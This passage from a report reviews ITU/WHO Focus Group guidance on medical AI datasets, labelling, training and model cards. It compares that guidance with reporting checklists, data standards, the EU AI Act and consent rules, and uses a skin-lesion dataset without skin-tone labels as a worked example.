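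Cecil and Freedman then sent medical experts the disputed passages, along with passages that GPT-5 had flagged and the annotators had not. By the experts' decisions, 90% of GPT-5's flags were correct, and the individual annotators had caught only 21% of the errors. The experts had read GPT-5's comments before making their final decisions, which may have swayed them. When two experts judged the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time, which is barely above chance when nearly every passage contains an error. Even so, a test using only passages with unanimous labels would have rejected a useful checker.

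Discarding disputed cases is easier to defend for training data. *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach* reports an F1 score of 87.05 out of 100 for a model trained only on images whose annotators agreed. The best model trained on one person's labels scored 84.82, despite having more images. Jamaludin, Windsor and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints*, likewise got their best results on MRI scans by training on labels the readers agreed on. But they also tested on agreed labels, so part of the gain may come from an easier test.

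DEL5.3 also allows people without medical qualifications to label data if they pass an assessment against expert labels. *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels* reports that adding three non-medical annotators to one medical annotator raised a model's average Dice score by 5.8%, compared with 9.2% when a second medical annotator was added instead.

### From patient records to a trained model

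DEL6, published as ITU's *AI training best practices specification* (2023), begins with preparing data. Hospital records have gaps, and the right way to handle them depends on why the values are missing. If a technician drops a blood sample, the gap is unrelated to the patient's health. If doctors order a test more often for older patients, the gaps depend on age, which is recorded. If people with severe depression skip a questionnaire about depression, the gaps depend on the missing answers themselves, and this case is the hardest to correct.

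DEL6 warns that deleting incomplete records assumes the gaps are unrelated to the data. The alternatives it lists include carrying forward a patient's last value, filling in an average, copying a value from a similar patient and predicting the value from other measurements. It offers little help in choosing among them, apart from some methods for the hardest case.

Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training data, such as rotated or cropped images, so that the model learns from more varied examples. DEL6 cautions that changing an image's colours can destroy the features that define a disease. For text, it suggests methods such as deleting random words, but warns that one wrong word can change the meaning of a sentence. For example, deleting "no" from "no sign of pneumonia" reverses the diagnosis.

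Developers must also choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each error. Grid search tries every combination, so five settings with ten values each require 100,000 training runs. Random search tries a limited number of random combinations. Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose the next combination and works best with fewer than 20 settings.

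A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training cases. Developers can detect this when performance stays high on the training data but gets worse on validation data, which they hold back from training to guide their choices. The remedies in DEL6 include stopping training early, using a simpler model, penalizing complexity and adding augmented data. A final test on completely unseen cases then measures the model's performance.

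A model that passes its tests may still fail elsewhere. For new populations, DEL6 suggests retraining on local data, collecting data from many centres and detecting patients unlike those in the training set. For new equipment, it suggests splitting the model into one part that outlines the anatomy and another that makes the diagnosis, so that a hospital with a different scanner only has to retrain the first part.

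The Focus Group's advice on change over time is weaker. It recommends recurrent neural networks, which process a patient's measurements in sequence. These models can follow one person's illness from visit to visit, but they can still become less accurate when new treatments or disease variants appear after training. Developers would need to test the model on later patients and keep checking it in use.

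### Reporting with a model card

For documentation, DEL6 adopts the model card, a short structured report that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It covers the model's details, intended uses and users, the factors that may affect performance, the measures used, the data, the results and ethical considerations. The results should cover combinations of factors, because a skin cancer model might work well for women overall and for dark-skinned patients overall but badly for dark-skinned women.

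An earlier draft, ITU's *AI training best practices specification* (2020), had more probing questions about how developers chose their decision thresholds, who might be harmed and how likely that was, and whether an external board had reviewed the work. The final version reduces most of these to short phrases, which developers can satisfy with less information. Neither version includes a question about how often the experts who labelled the test data agreed, although DEL5.3 recommends recording this. Without that figure, readers of a card cannot tell whether a 91% score came from all the patients or only from those with easy cases.

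### The missing rule about preparation

DEL6 tells developers to train and tune only on the training subset, but it does not extend this rule to data preparation. It describes mean imputation as replacing missing values with the average "across all data". A team that follows this literally will use test patients' values to fill gaps in the training data, which is a form of data leakage. Leakage from averages usually has a small effect, but using test data to choose which measurements to include can do much more damage.

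Suppose a team has 40 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 yes-or-no measurements that are as random as coin tosses. By chance, about 11 of the measurements will match the diagnosis in at least 30 of the 40 patients. If the team selects those 11 and then sets ten patients aside for testing, each measurement will on average match at least 75% of the test diagnoses, because the test patients helped to select it. If the team had selected measurements using only the other 30 patients, the expected match rate in the test would have been 50%, the correct result for noise. Splitting the patients first, then choosing measurements and calculating averages from the training patients alone, prevents this error.

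DEL6 also mentions privacy, security and ethics as important but does not discuss them in detail. Much of its technical advice dates from the 2020 draft, before ChatGPT was released. The models it names include ResNet-152, an image classifier, and BERT, an early language model. It recommends adapting an existing model, which is still common, but does not cover writing instructions for a general-purpose chatbot or checking the chatbot's free-text answers for errors.

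DEL6 describes itself as "a general introduction and background" and refers readers to specialist literature. As a beginner's guide from 2023, it can reasonably omit chatbots. Omitting the rule about preparation is harder to excuse, because beginners are the readers most likely to break it and stating it would have taken one sentence.

A new edition could draw on work from 2026. Jamaludin and colleagues kept each patient's scans together during cross-validation, then tested their models on data from other clinical trials. Fytas and colleagues tested existing models both as supplied and after adapting them to a local hospital, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling patients' examinations. Cecil and Freedman used a language model to look for errors that people had missed, but left the decision to human experts. Developers have continued to issue model cards since 2020, including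 one from Google DeepMind for Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026.

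## How do they compare with other standards for medical AI?

A company that builds software to detect skin cancer may publish a study of the software, share the photographs used to develop it, and sell it. Reporting guidelines cover the study, dataset standards cover the photographs, and laws and regulators' guidance cover the software as a product. The Focus Group's documents overlap with all three.

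### Guidelines for published studies

TRIPOD+AI (2024), by Collins, Moons and colleagues, is a checklist of 27 main items for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. It replaced a 2015 checklist. STARD-AI (2025), by Sounderajah and colleagues, has 40 items for studies of diagnostic accuracy. CLAIM, which Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues updated in 2024, covers AI in medical imaging.

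Like DEL5.4, these checklists call for disclosure and set no minimum quality, but some of their items call for more useful details. Since its first version in 2020, CLAIM has asked authors to state the level at which their training and test data are separate, such as image, patient or institution. This would reveal leakage between the two sets, which DEL5.4's percentages do not show. TRIPOD+AI calls for a justification of the sample size, results with confidence intervals for key groups of patients, and the qualifications of anyone whose judgement determined the outcome.

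Most of the texts compared here are newer than the deliverables, so the Focus Group can't fairly be blamed for not using them. But CLAIM's item on data splitting was three years old when the group approved DEL5.4. The reference list in DEL5.4 suggests that its editors drew little on other people's standards. Luis Oala, one of the two editors, co-wrote 12 of the 18 works listed. The list includes only one formal standard, a 1989 text on network security, and no medical reporting guidelines.

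Many journals enforce reporting guidelines by requiring a completed checklist, and an editor can return a paper that lacks one. The Focus Group's platform would have had similar power over data donors.

### Standards for datasets

DEL5.4 lists *Datasheets for Datasets*, in which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with answers to standard questions. These cover why someone created the dataset, whom it includes, who labelled it and which tasks it is unsuitable for. But none of DEL5.4's 50 requirements calls for a datasheet or a statement of unsuitable uses.

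The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published in December 2024, focus on bias in health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who document datasets and 11 are for people who use them. The first group includes a recommendation to describe which patients are missing from the data. Missing patients are harder to notice than errors in the recorded data.

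The ISO/IEC 5259 series, published in 2024 and 2025, applies to data for machine learning in any industry. One part defines ways to measure data quality, including completeness, balance and representativeness, and another sets requirements for managing data quality. Like DEL5.4, the series has no universal thresholds, but organizations are expected to set their own, a step that DEL5.4 omits.

IEEE 2801, a recommended practice from 2022, is specific to medical AI. It covers datasets from collection to updating, including annotation, staff training and privacy. A clinic could use it to fill part of the gap left by DEL5.2, the Focus Group's abandoned document on data collection.

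China's YY/T 1833 series is the standard most similar to DEL5.3. Part 2 covers datasets for AI medical devices and Part 3 covers annotation. Both date from 2022, and the "T" marks them as voluntary. Like DEL5.3, Part 3 addresses quality control of labelling by people, but there is no evidence that it contains the same three-stage procedure. A common background is plausible because six of the seven contributors named in DEL5.3 worked for Chinese companies or laboratories, though DEL5.3's bibliography does not include the Chinese series.

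### Rules for products

The EU's AI Act is the only text in this comparison that can keep a product off the market. Article 10 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that contain AI and need an outside conformity assessment. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also identify gaps in the data, examine it for biases likely to affect health, and take measures against those biases. The Act sets standards for data quality as well as disclosure, but no numerical thresholds.

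The AI Act's rules for medical devices do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a law firm's briefing, confirms that this covers most medical devices with AI. The amendment also clarifies a grace period, under which a manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the cut-off date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A skin cancer product launched before that date could therefore stay on sale for years without an Article 10 assessment.

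Article 10 may also never apply to medical devices in its present form. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements there. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, a separate proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements apply only if the Commission adopts a further legal act. Team-NB, an association of the private bodies that assess medical devices in Europe, expected such a move to transfer the AI requirements into the device laws and leave developers' duties unchanged, but that would depend on what the Commission wrote.

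RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the December proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported in late November 2026 that the full Parliament would vote in December. Member states must also agree before the law can change.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025, based on a 2021 text by the American, Canadian and British regulators. The principles call for test data that are independent of the training data, representative patients and reference standards suited to the purpose. They are not directly binding, but the regulators who wrote them also decide which products to approve.

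### Side by side

| Text | Who must comply | Data quality thresholds | Patient subgroups | Annotation | Documentation | Privacy | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five deliverables | Nobody; DEL5.1 was to apply to donors | None | Bias factors; age and gender | Detailed procedure | 50 data properties; model card | Consent, encryption, access control | Specialist validates data; yearly platform audit recommended |
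| TRIPOD+AI | Authors, if a journal requires it | None; justify sample size | Results for key groups | Assessors' qualifications | 27 main items | Ethics approval and consent | Peer review |
| STARD-AI | Authors, if a journal requires it | None | Bias and fairness | Reference standard | 40 items | Not a main subject | Peer review |
| CLAIM | Authors, if a journal requires it | None | Characteristics of cases | Source of labels; variation between annotators | Checklist | Method of removing identities | Peer review |
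| STANDING Together | Nobody | None | Main subject | Possible bias in labels | 18 recommendations | Secondary subject | None |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Organizations that adopt it | Users set their own | Balance and representativeness | Labelling process | Quality management records | Identifiability as a quality measure | Optional |
| IEEE 2801 | Organizations that adopt it | No universal figures | Not a main subject | Staff, tools and process | Quality management records | Included | Optional |
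| Datasheets for datasets | Nobody | None | Groups identified and their shares | Who labelled, and how | Standard questions | Consent and confidentiality | None |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk AI; devices from August 2028 | General standards in words | Groups the product is for | Covered, without a set procedure | Technical file | Limits on using sensitive data | Assessment body |
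| Regulators Forum principles | Nobody directly | None | Representative of intended patients | Suitable reference standard | Clear information for users | Security practices | Through national regulators |

The deliverables are strongest on annotation and on security during storage. The other texts generally require developers to explain how they labelled their data, while DEL5.3 gives them a procedure to follow. ITU's DEL5.5 recommends that accredited auditors inspect ITU and WHO every year, but these audits would test the platform's security, not the quality of its datasets. Under the AI Act, an assessment body can get access to the training and test data where it needs them.

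### A skin-lesion dataset without skin tone

Suppose a hospital offers 5,000 photographs of skin lesions with each patient's age and sex, but no record of skin tone. The test portion contains 200 melanomas, 190 on light skin and ten on dark skin. A model finds 171 of the 190 and five of the ten. Its overall detection rate of 88% (176 of 200) hides the difference between 90% for light skin and 50% for dark skin.

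The omission is common. In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (2022), Wen, Khan and colleagues examined 21 open datasets with 106,950 images. Only 2,436 images were labelled with a skin type, and 11 of those showed the two darkest of the six types on the usual scale. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues tested three models on 656 images chosen to include a range of skin tones, and all three performed worse on dark skin.

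None of the Focus Group's data documents would reliably bring the omission to light:

- DEL5.1 recommends describing potential biases but does not mention skin tone.
- DEL5.4 requires "data bias factors, if any", so a hospital that had never considered skin tone could honestly list none.
- DEL5.3 recommends recording age and gender only. A hospital could follow its list exactly and produce this dataset.
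- DEL5.5 would not prompt disclosure, because it concerns storage and access.
- DEL6 comes closest. It suggests that a model card "could include demographic or phenotypic groups", and skin tone is a phenotypic trait, meaning a visible characteristic. By then, though, someone has already trained the model.

The group's own regulatory paper is clearer. ITU's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2022) recommends giving users details of the training data, including its demographic composition, and testing on an outside dataset that represents the intended patients. Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) led two of the paper's six topic areas, and people from the British, Brazilian, Indian and Saudi regulators contributed. The data documents would have been better if their editors had turned these recommendations into specific fields to fill in.

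Of the other texts, STANDING Together would most directly recommend disclosure, since its purpose is to show which groups and information are missing. CLAIM calls for the demographic characteristics of the cases, but authors could satisfy it by reporting only age and sex. CLEAR Derm, a checklist specific to dermatology, covers skin tone.

Article 10 would require the developer to check whether the model misses melanomas on dark skin, because such errors endanger health. The article does not mention skin tone, and the developer would put the findings in a technical file for the assessment body, not in a public datasheet. Patients and doctors might learn of the problem only from the product's instructions, which must describe performance for particular groups "when appropriate".

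Experts could later label skin tone from the photographs, though lighting makes this unreliable. In the EU, such labels may count as data on racial origin. The amended AI Act allows developers to process sensitive data to detect bias if other data would not be sufficient, but they may not share the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Labels made on that legal basis alone could therefore not remain in a shared test set. Even with labels, the hospital would have to find more patients with dark skin, because there are too few cases. With five of ten melanomas detected, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 24% to 76%.

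### Written consent or a right to object

DEL5.1 requires each patient's written consent. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, does not require consent for reusing health records, but patients can object at any time without giving a reason. Researchers and companies will be able to apply to a public body for a permit to use the records for purposes that include training and testing medical AI, starting in March 2029 for most types of data.

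The difference affects which patients are included in a test. If 40% of patients return a consent form and they are mostly younger and healthier, a model's score will be weak evidence of how well it works for the other 60%. A right to object usually keeps more people in the data, including those who never answer letters, but it gives less control to patients who do not know they can object.

The European system compensates by strictly controlling access. Permit holders work in a secure computing environment and can take out only anonymous results. These rules would prevent the Focus Group's platform from copying European photographs into its own storage, even if DEL5.1 dropped the consent rule. A benchmark could still work if the operators sent the model to the data, an approach the Global Initiative now proposes to explore.

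### Who uses the guidance?

There is no evidence that a regulator, a later standard or a manufacturer relies on any of the five deliverables. ITU's 2025 summary of them is not outside uptake. Some developers may use the advice without citing it, and companies rarely publish their labelling manuals, so the absence of citations does not prove that nobody uses the deliverables.

The Focus Group's members have had some influence through research. DEL5.4 lists a 2022 study by Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues that tried out a transparency survey on three medical AI tools. Both of DEL5.4's editors co-wrote the study. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 radiology AI products on sale in the EU. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%, and information about training data was among the weak points.

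Better-known guidelines have not produced full disclosure either. In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (2022), Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues checked 152 studies against the original TRIPOD checklist and found that the median study reported 38.7% of the items. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) found a similar median, 39%, when they compared the documentation of 12 models from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, with the items in 15 reporting guidelines.

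Approval by a regulator does not guarantee public disclosure. For *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) read the public summaries of 692 devices and found that only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients studied. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a hospital choosing a product has only the public summaries.

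*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) gives some idea of how much voluntary principles can achieve. It scored the transparency of 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale and found an average of 3.3. Devices reviewed after the 2021 principles scored only 0.88 points higher than earlier ones, and other changes over those years may explain part of that improvement.

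### Do countries without their own rules benefit?

Many health ministries have neither a law on medical AI nor the staff to write one. Free guidance with the names of ITU and WHO on it could be a useful start for them, since ISO and IEEE normally charge for their standards. DEL5.3's procedure would also give an official who has to commission labels for tuberculosis X-rays more practical help than a principle that reference standards should be suitable.

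Copyright makes this harder. Four of the five documents carry the notice "All rights reserved", so a ministry needs ITU's written permission to reproduce any part of them. ITU has released the fifth, DEL5.1, under a licence that lets anyone translate and adapt it for non-commercial use, but it was written for a platform that the ministry does not have.

The opposing argument is that the deliverables add little to what is already available. The Regulators Forum's principles, STANDING Together, CLAIM and datasheets are also free, and most of them are more recent. They also don't contain two of the deliverables' errors. DEL5.4 gives an example of testing a model on its own training data, and DEL5.3 inverts the weights for kappa. Small ministries are the readers least likely to notice such errors, so copying the deliverables unchanged could do harm.

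This argument is convincing for DEL5.4 and most of DEL6, which have better substitutes. It is weaker for DEL5.3's labelling procedure and DEL5.1's questions about who has seen the test data, because the free alternatives offer less detail on both. A ministry could use those two parts, add CLAIM's item on splitting data by patient, and use STANDING Together to check who is missing from the data.
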